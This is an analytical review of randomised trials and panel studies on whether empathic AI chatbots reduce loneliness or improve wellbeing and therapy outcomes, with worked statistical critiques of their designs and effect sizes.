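The partner that expressed more empathy helped less, so the empathy score failed to predict which partner would do more good. But the trial does not isolate empathy as the cause, because the partners differed in almost everything else. A fellow student is going through the same upheaval, can suggest going to an event together and may become a friend. As Petrova (2026) points out in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, the human pairs had also met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting. To test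 whether Sam's empathy did any good, the researchers would have needed to compare Sam with a less empathic version of the same chatbot.

The students were also not very lonely to begin with, which left less room for improvement, although those who texted a peer still improved. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, thinks a chatbot might do more for people with few chances to meet others, such as isolated elderly people. The abstract of *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* is more restrained than most of the headlines, calling the result "initial evidence" that a peer "may be more effective".

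### Neutral and engaging voices

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, with about 109 people in each of the nine combinations. The comparison between the two voices is the closest to a test of warmth. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use of it.

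The paper's first version appeared in March 2025, and its abstract described some kinds of chatbot use as having "initially appeared beneficial in mitigating loneliness". The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, states that the team detected no significant effects of the experimental conditions. Both versions describe the same trial, so the later, more cautious summary should replace the earlier one. Not all news reports use the revised summary, and 404 Media's article on the texting trial still quotes the March wording.

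The absence of a significant effect is weaker evidence here than in Kirk's trial. If the 981 people were divided evenly, each mode had about 327. The 95% interval around a difference between two groups of that size is roughly

±1.96 × √(1/327 + 1/327) = ±0.15 SD

Adjusting for each person's starting score would narrow this somewhat, but the trial could still easily have missed a difference of 0.1 SD between the neutral and engaging voices. It provides evidence against a large effect of vocal style but little evidence about a small one.

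Both versions also report that people who used the chatbot more were lonelier, saw less of other people, and were more dependent on the AI. Although the trial was randomised, participants decided for themselves how much to use the chatbot, so this finding is only a correlation and doesn't show that heavy use makes people lonely.

A participant whose relationship ends in the second week might be lonelier at the end of the month than at the start, and might also talk to the chatbot for an hour every night because nobody else is in the flat. Her data would look exactly as they would if the chatbot had made her lonely. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start doesn't solve the problem, because her loneliness began after the first questionnaire. Some evidence suggests that loneliness does drive use. Dunigan Folk, a co-author of the texting trial, told 404 Media about a year-long survey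 of more than 2,000 people in which isolation predicted later chatbot use about as strongly as chatbot use predicted later isolation. To separate the effect of loneliness on use from the effect of use on loneliness, researchers would have to assign minutes of use at random, for instance by capping some people's daily use.

Heavy use may well do some harm to some people, and nothing here rules that out. The correlation is a good reason to test this in a trial.

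### An exercise coach with three levels of empathy

In the three trials above, people either noticed the difference between partners or could easily have noticed it. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that users hardly noticed how empathic a chatbot was but may have responded to its empathy anyway. (This team, at Columbia University and Sony, has no connection with the texting trial.) Their trial measured physical activity, which is not a wellbeing outcome in the sense used here but is a real change in someone's life, and it isolated the effect of empathy better than any of the others.

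The team built a WhatsApp coach that used GPT-4o to help inactive people walk more. Every 48 hours, it asked how the person had been, whether they had done their planned activity, and how they had felt while doing it. All three versions of the coach followed the same agenda. One had instructions not to be empathetic. The standard version showed GPT-4o's usual level of empathy. The third looked for openings for empathy in each message, such as "I could have done better", and replied as health professionals had replied to similar remarks in an earlier study. Each participant used one version per week for six weeks, trying each version twice, in one of three orders.

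Participants' weekly ratings of the coach's empathy were 4.62, 4.79 and 4.96 for the three versions, from least to most empathetic, and the differences were not statistically significant. Some people rated the version without empathy highest. In interviews, one said she "did not think that it was about empathy". Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, scored the version without empathy significantly lower than the other two on all three of its criteria. Its scores for those two did not differ significantly, so in practice the trial compared something closer to two levels of empathy than three.

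The main result was the change in daily steps from the first to the last check-in of each week. On average, steps fell by 96 in weeks with the unempathetic version, rose by 82 with the standard version and rose by 99 with the most empathetic one, which is the order one would expect if empathy helped. The average number of steps, however, was highest with the standard version (5,217), followed by the most empathetic (4,885) and the unempathetic one (4,741). None of these differences was statistically significant.

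The analysis covers only 13 people. The study began with 33, of whom 16 left before they had met all three versions, and the researchers excluded four more because of incomplete surveys or a faulty setup. A rough calculation shows how little 13 people can establish. Step counts vary a lot, since one rainy weekend can cost someone thousands of steps. Suppose the difference between a person's weeks with one version and with another has an SD of 1,500 steps across people, which is an assumption but a moderate one. The 95% interval around the average difference is then

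±2.18 × 1,500 / √13 ≈ ±907 steps

where 2.18 takes the place of the usual 1.96 because the sample is so small. The weekly changes with the most and least empathetic versions differed by 194 steps. The interval would run from about 700 steps in favour of the unempathetic coach to 1,100 in favour of the empathetic one. The data are compatible with a substantial benefit, with no effect and with a substantial disadvantage.

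Two results did reach statistical significance. Participants' intention to follow the coach's advice, and their confidence that they could, rose faster with the most empathetic version than with the unempathetic one. The difference was 0.011 points a day on a five-point scale, or about half a point over six weeks. But the p-values were 0.031 and 0.047, and the team found no significant difference on many other measures, so one or two results of this strength could easily have arisen by chance. The unempathetic version also had the higher average for both intention and confidence.

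Li and colleagues also point to the dropouts. Of the 18 people who did not finish, nine had their last conversation with the unempathetic version, six with the standard one and three with the most empathetic one. If the version made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about one time in four or five.

They suggest that people can respond to warmth without noticing it, just as a friendly tone can make advice more persuasive to someone who is barely listening. In support, they report that when Gemini judged a conversation to be warmer, the participant tended to rate the coach's advice as more useful. The correlation was only 0.25, and the causation could run the other way, since a cheerful participant who likes the advice probably draws warmer replies. The idea is still worth taking seriously. If it is right, warmth could benefit users without that benefit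 showing up in their ratings of empathy. This would be the opposite of Kirk's trial, where the ratings suggested a benefit that did not occur.

A much larger change took place under all three versions. Participants' daily step counts rose by about 69 with each day in the study, or some 2,900 extra steps a day by the end of six weeks. Several said that the regular check-ins had kept them going, and one felt "pressured to do something" because the coach would ask again. The study had no group without a coach, so it can't show how much of the rise the coach caused. One participant liked the empathetic version in calm weeks but found its reflective questions overwhelming when she was stressed. Most of the 106 people who answered the recruitment survey leaned towards a direct coach over an empathetic one.

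With the same design and assumed SD, a trial would need roughly 470 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 194 steps.

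## What weeks of personal conversation with AI do to people

Other researchers have followed users for a year, or have run trials that vary whether people talk to an AI about their lives rather than how warm the AI is. In the largest of these trials, people enjoyed the conversations but were lonelier at the end of the month than those who had carried on as usual.

### A month of daily conversations in France

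In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of a large group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, about their experiences, feelings, goals or concerns. The other half lived as usual. Compared with this control group, the conversation group became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, reported more depressive feelings, and ate dinner alone more often.

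Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that there were 12,365 participants and that the conversation group rated its talks as enjoyable, and as more pleasant on average than the control group rated theirs. (Some people in the control group presumably talked to an AI about personal matters anyway.) The conversation group still had worse outcomes. This doesn't show that enjoying the conversations caused the worse outcomes. Within the conversation group, the people who enjoyed their talks most may have fared better than the rest, and a comparison of group averages can't rule that out.

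The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, which matters because in such a large trial even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. If N people split evenly between two groups, the smallest significant difference is about

1.96 × 2/√N = 1.96 × 2/√12,365 ≈ 0.035 SD

If the number of dinners people eat alone each week has an SD of 2.5, then 0.035 SD is 0.09 dinners a week, or one extra dinner alone every eleven weeks. The real effects could be several times larger than this minimum. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) calculated in *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, the plan they wrote before the trial, that 8,000 completed questionnaires would give them an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 SD. Every type of outcome changed for the worse, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But lonely people also tend to be dissatisfied with their lives,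 so these outcomes are not independent evidence.

The main estimate in the plan covers everyone assigned to the conversations, including people who soon gave up. If only half of them had changed their behaviour, an average effect of 0.05 SD would mean an effect of 0.10 SD on those who did.

The passive control group is a larger problem. Unlike the control group, people in the conversation group had a daily task, had to think about their personal lives every day, and knew that researchers were interested in the result. Writing about their worries in a notebook for a month might have had the same effect. There is some evidence that the topic matters. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, people who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy with the same AI. A control group that kept a diary on the same subjects would have separated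 the effect of the AI from the effect of thinking about one's personal life.

The researchers also assigned the conversations, asking ordinary adults to talk to an AI every day. A participant on day 19 of the trial may have had to search for a worry on an otherwise pleasant evening, whereas someone who turns to ChatGPT after a row with her sister has chosen the moment and has something to discuss. The trial is therefore the right test of whether AI could relieve loneliness across a whole population, but it is weaker evidence of what happens to people who talk to an AI when they feel like it.

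Dropout can easily distort an effect of this size. Fréget and colleagues expected to lose about 20% of participants. In a pilot study with 1,000 people, dropout didn't differ between the groups, and for the full trial they planned a check called Lee bounds. Suppose 82% of the control group and 78% of the conversation group fill in the last questionnaire. The analyst calculates the effect twice, deleting the surplus 4.9% of the control group's answers each time, first from the loneliest people and then from the least lonely. The effect is robust to the difference in dropout if it appears in both calculations. If scores follow a bell curve, deleting 4.9% from one end moves a group's average by about 0.11 SD. In the worst case, a difference of four percentage points in dropout could therefore create or conceal an effect of 0.1 SD.

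The researchers never saw the conversations. Participants recorded the days on which they talked to an AI and reported the total at the end. This protected their privacy and may have made them more candid, but it leaves open why they became lonelier. The researchers' plan included two opposing possibilities each for mood and social life. Talking might help people express their concerns, or it might lead them to ruminate, which means going over problems without resolving them. AI could help people cope and so see more of their friends, or it could take their friends' place. The results match the pessimistic prediction in both cases. The researchers hadn't committed to either prediction, so there is little reason to suspect that they went looking for harm. But they would need the transcripts to show that people had ruminated. Fréget is only guessing when he tells Osmonbekov that he "would imagine"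 some conversations reinforce grievances or prolong rumination.

### Relief straight after a conversation

An earlier series of experiments seems to contradict the French result. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) asked people to chat for 15 minutes a day for a week with Jessie, a caring and friendly companion that ran on GPT-4. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale just before and just after each chat. The average rating fell from 36.6 before a chat to 30.7 after it, with a drop on each of the seven days.

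A control group only rated its loneliness once a day. After chatting, the chatbot group's scores averaged about 5.5 points lower than the control group's. The control group must therefore have averaged about 36 over the week, almost the same as the chatbot group before its chats. People felt better after talking to Jessie, but by the next day they were about as lonely as the control group. The experiment therefore provides good evidence of daily relief but hardly any evidence that the relief accumulates.

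Loneliness also declined in the control group, by 1.4 points a day. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people may have experienced the daily check-in itself as caring. More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than the control group (14%), but the results were similar when the team included those who had left.

Another of their experiments bears more directly on whether ratings predict outcomes. The team assigned 1,381 people to spend 15 minutes with Jessie, with a formal assistant that offered no emotional responses, or with a limited assistant that could do little more than sums and grammar. All three ran on the same model. Jessie scored 70.6 out of 100 for making people feel heard, and the formal assistant scored 24.9. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie, by 2.1 with the formal assistant, and not at all with the limited one. Feeling heard statistically accounted for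 much of Jessie's advantage, and for more of it than Jessie's conversational competence did.

Here, the recipients' ratings did go with a measured change in loneliness. But participants rated both within minutes of the same conversation, and people who have just enjoyed a chat may answer every question that follows more positively. De Freitas and colleagues did rule out the possibility that the improvement came from asking people about loneliness twice. In a further experiment, people answered the loneliness questions only after the chat, and those who had talked to Jessie still scored lower than those who had talked to the limited assistant (25.6 compared with 36.9).

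The results also depended on what talking to an AI was compared with. In a single-session experiment, loneliness fell by 6.8 points after talking to an AI and by 7.1 after talking to a human stranger, but rose by 4.9 among people who had to do nothing for 15 minutes. The comparison with the stranger is more useful, because people would rarely do nothing as an alternative to using a chatbot.

### How the design of a trial affects its answer

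In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 Americans to either chat with Replika, a companion app, or play Wordle and other word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health in any of the weekly surveys.

| Trial | What the control group did | Length | When people reported loneliness | Loneliness in the AI group |
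|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | One short questionnaire a day | 7 days | Just before and just after each chat | Lower after chats |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Word games | 21 days | Days 1, 7, 14 and 21 | No significant difference |
| Fréget and colleagues | Life as usual | 28 days | Start and end of the month | Higher |

The timing of the questions probably explains most of the disagreement between the first and last rows. A person can feel less lonely for an hour after every chat and still be slightly lonelier in general because she has stopped ringing her brother in the evenings. De Freitas and colleagues would record the relief, while the French team would record the general increase in loneliness. In the student texting trial, too, UBC reports that chatting with a bot reduced negative mood without reducing loneliness two weeks later.

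Guingrich and Graziano may have found no harm because their control group played word games, which are also a solitary activity on a screen. If ten minutes of Replika replaced ten minutes with other people, ten minutes of Wordle did too, so the comparison would hide the effect of that loss. A comparison with people who lived as usual would include it. The first comparison measures the effect specific to talking with an AI, while the second measures the whole effect of adding an AI conversation to someone's day.

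The effects of a chatbot may also change as the novelty wears off. De Freitas and colleagues saw the sharpest drop in loneliness after the first chat, so that first impression considerably affects the results of a week-long trial. It affects the results of a four-week trial much less, and habits such as eating alone have time to form.

Size matters as well. Guingrich and Graziano analysed the 155 people who finished, 78 with Replika and 77 with word games. The 95% interval around a difference between groups of that size is about

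±1.96 × √(1/78 + 1/77) = ±0.31 SD

Their result is therefore compatible with either a benefit or a harm of 0.2 SD. It doesn't contradict the French trial, which could detect effects about a sixth as large.

The groups did differ in one way. On days 7 and 14, the Replika group agreed more strongly with statements such as "I want or need company right now", averaging about 1.9 on a five-point scale compared with about 1.5 in the word-game group. The difference had disappeared by day 21. Chatting with Replika may have reminded people of what they were missing, which could be good if it led them to seek out their friends, or bad if the need went unmet. The difference could also be due to chance, since the study used five measures and several surveys.

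Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike, crediting it with feelings or consciousness, were much more likely to think it had helped their relationships with family and friends. The correlation was between 0.61 and 0.71, depending on the week. But their scores on the social health questionnaire, which covers those relationships without mentioning Replika, were unrelated to how humanlike they found it, so the benefit they reported did not show up there.

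### One conversation about a personal problem

People also ask AI for advice, which could improve their lives long after the conversation ends. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,302 UK adults. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A control group spent the same time talking to it about hobbies and interests. About 95% returned two to three weeks later, and dropout was similar across the groups.

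Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the AI's advice, about 16 percentage points more than in the control group. The control group's figure was also high, at 59.5%, because GPT-4o offers suggestions even when the subject is gardening. People were not much more cautious when more was at stake, and 62% of those with the most severe problems reported acting on the AI's advice.

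People who discussed a problem had no better wellbeing afterwards than the control group, who discussed hobbies. The team combined ten questionnaires, including versions of the PHQ, the GAD and the WHO-5, into one score. Immediately after the conversation, the problem group scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15 lower). Two to three weeks later, it scored 0.02 lower (interval 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher). The paper's abstract describes the first result as a temporary reduction in wellbeing, but the reduction is relative to the hobby group. Elsewhere in the paper, Luettgau and colleagues write that the conversations gave people a temporary lift, whatever they talked about.

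People who followed the advice felt better than those who didn't, and they credited the advice. This was equally true of people who followed advice about their hobbies. Most likely, people with the energy to act on a suggestion are already doing better than people without it. A developer who surveyed only satisfied users who had followed the advice would miss this.

For half of those who discussed a problem, GPT-4o had access to their age, questionnaire answers and other personal details. They followed its advice slightly more often than people who got advice without this information (77.7% compared with 73.6%). Their wellbeing at follow-up was also slightly higher, by 0.05, but they still did no better than the hobby group.

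The trial had no group that went without a conversation, so it can't show whether both kinds of conversation helped a little or neither did. It also tested only a single session, and software blocked potentially harmful advice before anyone saw it. About 6% to 8% of people in every group had noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety at follow-up. This was as common after chatting about hobbies as after discussing problems, so there is no sign that discussing problems caused it.

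### Two weeks without AI assistants

All these trials gave people AI conversations they might not otherwise have had. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead asked people to stop using AI. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and paid about half of them to give up AI assistants for two weeks. The others gave them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices.

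Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group. Its members also reported more in-person contact and social support, and their working hours didn't change significantly. Unlike in the French trial, there was no significant effect on mood or broader wellbeing.

These people mostly didn't use AI for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in their past chats. In *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026), Dora Zhao said it was still unclear how such mundane use affects wellbeing. When the team asked the two-week group about its social life, 7.7% of the answers mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have asked an AI, such as a recipe from a relative or ideas from a colleague. If that is how the effect arises,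 the AI's warmth matters little, because a cold but efficient assistant would displace just as many of these small exchanges.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from the break, as one would expect if old habits of using AI had crowded out contact with other people. But those who spent more time with AI each day did not benefit more, although the break freed more of their time. Two weeks after the break, the group that took it was still 0.16 SD less lonely than the control group. Its members reported using AI less than the control group did, but ChatGPT records from participants who shared their data showed no significant difference.

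The effect is small for a trial designed to detect differences of 0.3 SD, and dropout may have biased it. In the two-week group, 86% of people completed the final questionnaire of the two weeks, compared with 74% of the control group, perhaps because the first group stood to earn an $80 bonus and the second $5.71. By the same worst-case calculation as for the French trial, this gap could shift the result by about 0.25 SD. A bias that large is unlikely, because an analysis that gave extra weight to people resembling those who had left produced a similar estimate of the effect. But a bias less than half that size could account for the whole effect. Participants also knew they were taking a break, and many people have heard that screens make them lonely, so expectations may have influenced their answers.

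### Loneliness and chatbot use over a year

None of these trials lasted longer than a month, and no one is likely to assign people to a chatbot for a year. Evidence on longer periods comes from panels, in which researchers repeatedly survey the same people, who use AI as they like. This brings back the problem of reverse causation, since loneliness can lead to AI use as well as result from it.

A single survey can't show whether AI use makes people lonely or lonely people turn to AI. The French research institute CRÉDOC (2026) found that 23% of people under 40 in France used an AI for psychological support or as a friend or romantic partner, and that such use was associated with feeling unwell and lonely. Researchers sometimes overlook this problem when they describe their own results. In a Stanford University article (2026) about a study that correlated chatbot use with wellbeing, the computer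 scientist Diyi Yang says that in many cases people "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". The correlation is consistent with that statement, but also with people having been lonely before they used chatbots.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed people four times over 12 months to try to separate the two directions. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia answered at least one survey, and 979 answered all four. In each survey, between 26% and 30% of respondents had used chatbots socially in the previous four months, for regular conversation, companionship or advice on life decisions.

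The usual method for such data is a cross-lagged model. In its simplest form, it consists of two equations, one for each direction:

loneliness at survey 2 = a × loneliness at survey 1 + b × use at survey 1 + error

use at survey 2 = c × use at survey 1 + d × loneliness at survey 1 + error

The terms a and c reflect people's tendency to stay as they are. The "cross-lagged" terms are b and d. If b is above zero, among people who were equally lonely at the first survey, those who used chatbots more were lonelier at the second. If d is above zero, among people who used chatbots equally, the lonelier ones went on to use them more.

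Folk and Dunn found that emotional isolation, measured with one question, predicted later chatbot use, and that chatbot use predicted later isolation. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still used chatbots more four months later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. The effects were also small, according to a comment from Folk quoted in Adevărul's *Singurătatea nu se tratează cu AI*. He and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

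A cross-lagged model can establish the order of events, which is more than a single survey can do. It can also rule out the simplest version of reverse causation, in which measured loneliness at the start explains everything. But it only adjusts for what the questionnaire captures, and answers to a single question are noisy. Suppose that people's true loneliness never changes and that chatbots have no effect on it. Lonelier people simply use chatbots more, so that use has a correlation of 0.2 with each survey's loneliness score. If the question is noisy enough that people's answers at the two surveys have a correlation of only 0.6, the model gives

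b = (0.2 − 0.6 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.2²) ≈ 0.08

Chatbots would appear to increase loneliness even if they had no effect. With a steadier measure, whose scores correlate at 0.9 between the two surveys, b would shrink to 0.02. Folk and Dunn's results resemble this pattern, since the effect of use appeared with the single question but not with the measure they describe as more stable. Noise is only one possible reason for this difference. A stable measure also leaves less change for chatbot use to explain, and emotional isolation may respond faster than social connection.

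More elaborate versions of the model compare each person with their own average, which removes fixed differences such as shyness, but they can't remove the effect of things that change during the year. For example, a man who switches to night shifts may start chatting with an AI in the first month and lose touch with his friends by the fifth. The shifts caused both, even though the chatbot use came first. Folk and Dunn asked about several events of this kind, including moving house and breakups, and found that none was followed by greater chatbot use. These events are therefore an unlikely explanation, though no list of such events can be complete.

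### Users of a companion app after 12 months

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is another panel study, of people who were already in the habit of using AI for companionship. The researchers, some of whom also worked on the study of the two-week break, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters. About a year later, 439 of them answered a second survey. The researchers measured how intensively people used chatbots, how much they used them for companionship, and how much they disclosed about themselves.

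Their abstract links sustained companionship with chatbots to lower wellbeing, mainly through less time with other people. The results support this less strongly than the abstract suggests. After the team adjusted for earlier wellbeing and for use at the second survey, how people used chatbots at the start did not significantly predict their wellbeing a year later. The link was indirect, in that people who used chatbots heavily at the start tended to still do so a year later, and heavy use at that point was associated with lower wellbeing at the same time.

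The evidence that chatbots displaced human contact also comes from the second survey alone, because the first didn't ask how much time people spent with others. A person whose use was one SD more intensive spent 0.17 SD less time with people in person, and each SD of time with people went with about 0.15 SD of wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect:

−0.17 × 0.15 ≈ −0.02 SD

With time in company held constant, the association between intensive use and wellbeing was −0.06. This was not statistically significant, but it was more than twice as large as the indirect effect through reduced contact. By these estimates, reduced contact accounts for less than a third of the total association, so the claim that it "mainly" explains the association is hard to justify.

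Since the team measured all three variables at the same time, the causation could also run in the other direction. Someone who becomes depressed may stop going out, and then talk to a character on Character.AI to fill the time. The model's estimates would be much the same either way. Surveying people's time with others at the start and at several later points would help to distinguish these explanations, and Zhang and colleagues call for more frequent surveys.

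The study also lost 63% of its original participants, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. People with higher wellbeing at the start were less likely to answer the second survey a year later, and so were those who used chatbots most intensively. The team used a statistical correction for this, but it relies on a model of who returns and can't recover what the missing people would have said.

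## Whether a felt bond with a therapy chatbot predicts recovery

Most of the people in the trials and surveys so far were not in treatment. Therapy chatbots are meant for people with symptoms, and several trials have found that they help. Psychotherapists have argued since the 1940s that a therapist's empathy helps make therapy work. If feeling understood predicts later wellbeing in any group, it should do so among people who use therapy chatbots.

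### Therapists' empathy and their clients' recovery

The link is well established for human therapists. *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) pooled 82 groups of clients, totaling 6,138 people, and found a correlation of 0.28 between the therapist's empathy and the client's outcome (95% interval 0.23 to 0.33). If both scores follow a bell curve, about 59% of clients whose therapists score above average for empathy also have an above-average outcome, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

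The strength of the link depends on who judges the empathy. An earlier review by mostly the same team, *Empathy* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2011), gives separate correlations for four kinds of measure.

| Measure of the therapist's empathy | Correlation with outcome | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Rating by the client | 0.32 | 38 |
| Rating by an observer, often from a short recording | 0.25 | 27 |
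| Rating by the therapist | 0.20 | 11 |
| How accurately the therapist predicts the client's answers about themselves | 0.08 (not significant) | 5 |

The client's rating comes from the recipient of the empathy, and the observer's comes from a third party, as in the studies of chatbot replies. Observers typically heard two to five minutes of a session, yet their ratings predicted the outcome almost as well as the clients' did, and the difference was not significant. This is the best evidence that an outsider's empathy rating can help predict recovery. However, the observers heard a small sample of a long relationship. Clients in the 2018 review had an average of 25 sessions, according to Mad in America, a website that reports critically on psychiatry, so a few minutes of tape represented many hours of similar treatment, much more than a chatbot's single reply to a stranger on Reddit does.

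Some of the correlation may also come from what the studies counted as an outcome. The 2011 review counted client satisfaction and progress ratings made just after a session, as well as changes in symptoms. Empathy predicted broad measures such as satisfaction slightly better than it predicted the others, and Elliott and colleagues point out that the broad measures begin to overlap with empathy itself.

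It is also unclear whether empathy causes recovery, because a client who talks openly is easier to understand and might recover well with any competent therapist. Elliott's team accepts part of this point. In the passage that Mad in America quotes, they suggest that empathy may depend on the client at least as much as on the therapist.

### Counting empathic replies

A later review, *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023), fits less well with the idea that empathic wording helps by itself. The researchers examined how often therapists reflect back what a client has told them, for example by paraphrasing it or naming the feeling behind it. Across 22 groups of clients, the correlation between using these reflections and the outcome after therapy was 0.03 (interval −0.06 to 0.13). Reflections also did not predict how the client responded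 within the session.

The review includes a failed reflection that helps explain this result. A client called Paula has been talking about her feelings of failure, and her therapist guesses where they come from. Paula sighs, stays silent for almost nine seconds and then says no. A researcher who counts reflections would score this one the same as a reflection that made another client feel understood for the first time. Elliott and colleagues conclude that timing, delivery and the therapist's willingness to correct a wrong guess matter more than the number of reflections.

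Paraphrase and validation are also what chatbots produce most reliably, as Gueorguieva and colleagues found when they mapped the template behind AI replies. A reader who rates such a reply highly may be judging how well it fits the person, which is closer to what Elliott's observers did, or may be giving credit for the usual phrases. Most of the chatbot studies can't distinguish between the two, because the person who wrote the message never gets the chance to say that the reply is wrong.

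The zero correlation could hide a real benefit if therapists offer more reflections to clients who are making little progress. Much of the evidence also comes from one approach, motivational interviewing for drug and alcohol problems.

More empathy may even hinder some treatments. In exposure therapy, a client with a fear of germs might touch a door handle and then not wash, and the anxiety this causes is part of the treatment. Nook and Zaki (2026), in *Empathy Regulation in Clinical Science*, argue that a therapist who shares too much of the client's distress will be tempted to cut the exercise short or offer reassurance. They cite several studies in which therapists who described themselves as more empathic delivered exposure therapy less well. In motivational interviewing, by contrast, they think therapists should share more of the client's feelings. Their argument concerns what therapists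 feel, and a chatbot may not feel anything, but one that has learned to soothe could also end an exercise early or offer reassurance.

### Doctors and their patients

Studies of doctors show a similar pattern. *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations* compared how patients and clinicians rated the clinicians' empathy in the same conversations. On a scale that ran up to 100, patients gave an average score of 85 and clinicians gave themselves 62, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.12. Patients who perceived more empathy were less anxious after the consultation and reported better emotional wellbeing, while the clinicians' own scores predicted neither. However, the link with anxiety only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.042), and patients who felt calmer may have judged the clinician more kindly.

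*Role of GP empathy on patient-reported outcomes in telephone consultations* illustrates how much the link between rated empathy and outcomes depends on which outcome is measured. The researchers divided patients into thirds by how they scored their general practitioner on the CARE measure, the ten-item questionnaire from the multiple sclerosis study. In face-to-face appointments, the odds of being satisfied were 36 times as high in the top third as in the bottom third. The odds of enablement, a patient's sense of being better able to cope with an illness, were six times as high. If half the patients in the bottom third were satisfied and half felt enabled, these ratios would mean that 97% of the top third were satisfied and 86% felt enabled.

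Satisfaction is largely the patient's opinion of the doctor, so the first figure partly compares one opinion with another. Enablement has more to do with the patient's own life, and the link there is much weaker. Because the same patients supplied all the answers, some of the remaining link may come from a general tendency to answer favourably.

### Two trials of therapy chatbots

Therapy researchers usually study empathy as part of the working alliance, which is the client's agreement with a helper on goals and the tasks for reaching them, together with the felt bond between them. The bond is the part closest to feeling heard. Flückiger (2018) reports that across more than 300 studies, clients with a stronger alliance had better outcomes. This held whoever rated the alliance, and in internet therapy as well as face to face. Internet therapy usually still involves a human therapist, so the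 result may not apply to chatbots.

Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026), tested the link between a felt bond and recovery with a chatbot. They randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to a conversational AI, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, anxiety on the GAD-7 had fallen 2.17 points more in the AI group than in group therapy (interval 1.67 to 2.67), and 2.15 points more than on the waiting list. Depression on the PHQ-9 had fallen 1.99 points more in the AI group than on the waiting list. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ among the groups.

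If the scores have an SD of about 5 points, these are effects of roughly 0.4 SD, which would be worthwhile for something that students can use at any hour. The advantage over group therapy needs a second look, though. The two anxiety figures differ by only 0.02 points, so the students in group therapy did about as well as those who were waiting. The chatbot outperformed a treatment that, in this trial, did nothing measurable for anxiety. (Group therapy did more for general wellbeing, where it came out about 3.4 points ahead of the waiting list on the 100-point WHO-5, and the chatbot about 9.2 points ahead.)

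The alliance result from Shoshani and colleagues is the most favourable in the chatbot literature to the idea that a felt bond matters. Their structural equation model, which estimates several relationships at once, gave a coefficient of −0.58 between perceived alliance and symptoms (interval −0.69 to −0.46). With the other variables in the model held constant, a student whose alliance score was one SD higher tended to have a symptom change that was 0.58 SD better. Students who reported a stronger alliance also tended to use the chatbot more (0.31).

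The coefficient of −0.58 is surprisingly large, about twice the size of the correlation for the empathy of human therapists, although a coefficient in such a model is not quite the same as a simple correlation. Either the alliance matters far more with software than with people, which nobody predicted, or something other than the alliance's effect has enlarged the figure. The trial did not randomise the strength of the alliance, so this part of the study shows only a correlation.

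*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot that composes its own replies, with people who had more serious problems. The 210 adults had major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. One group was on a waiting list, and the other used Therabot for eight weeks, with daily reminders for the first four. Symptoms of all three conditions fell significantly more in the Therabot group, at both four and eight weeks. Its members sent 260 messages on average and used the chatbot for about six hours in the first four weeks.

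Therabot users also rated the alliance 3.59 out of 5 on average, which Heinz and colleagues describe as comparable to ordinary outpatient therapy. The average improvement and the average alliance rating can't establish that people recovered because they had bonded with Therabot. Both averages could be the same even if the people who felt closest to it improved no more than those who found it mechanical. And because the control group was on a waitlist, the trial can't separate the effect of the bond from that of the exercises, the daily reminders or the expectation of getting better.

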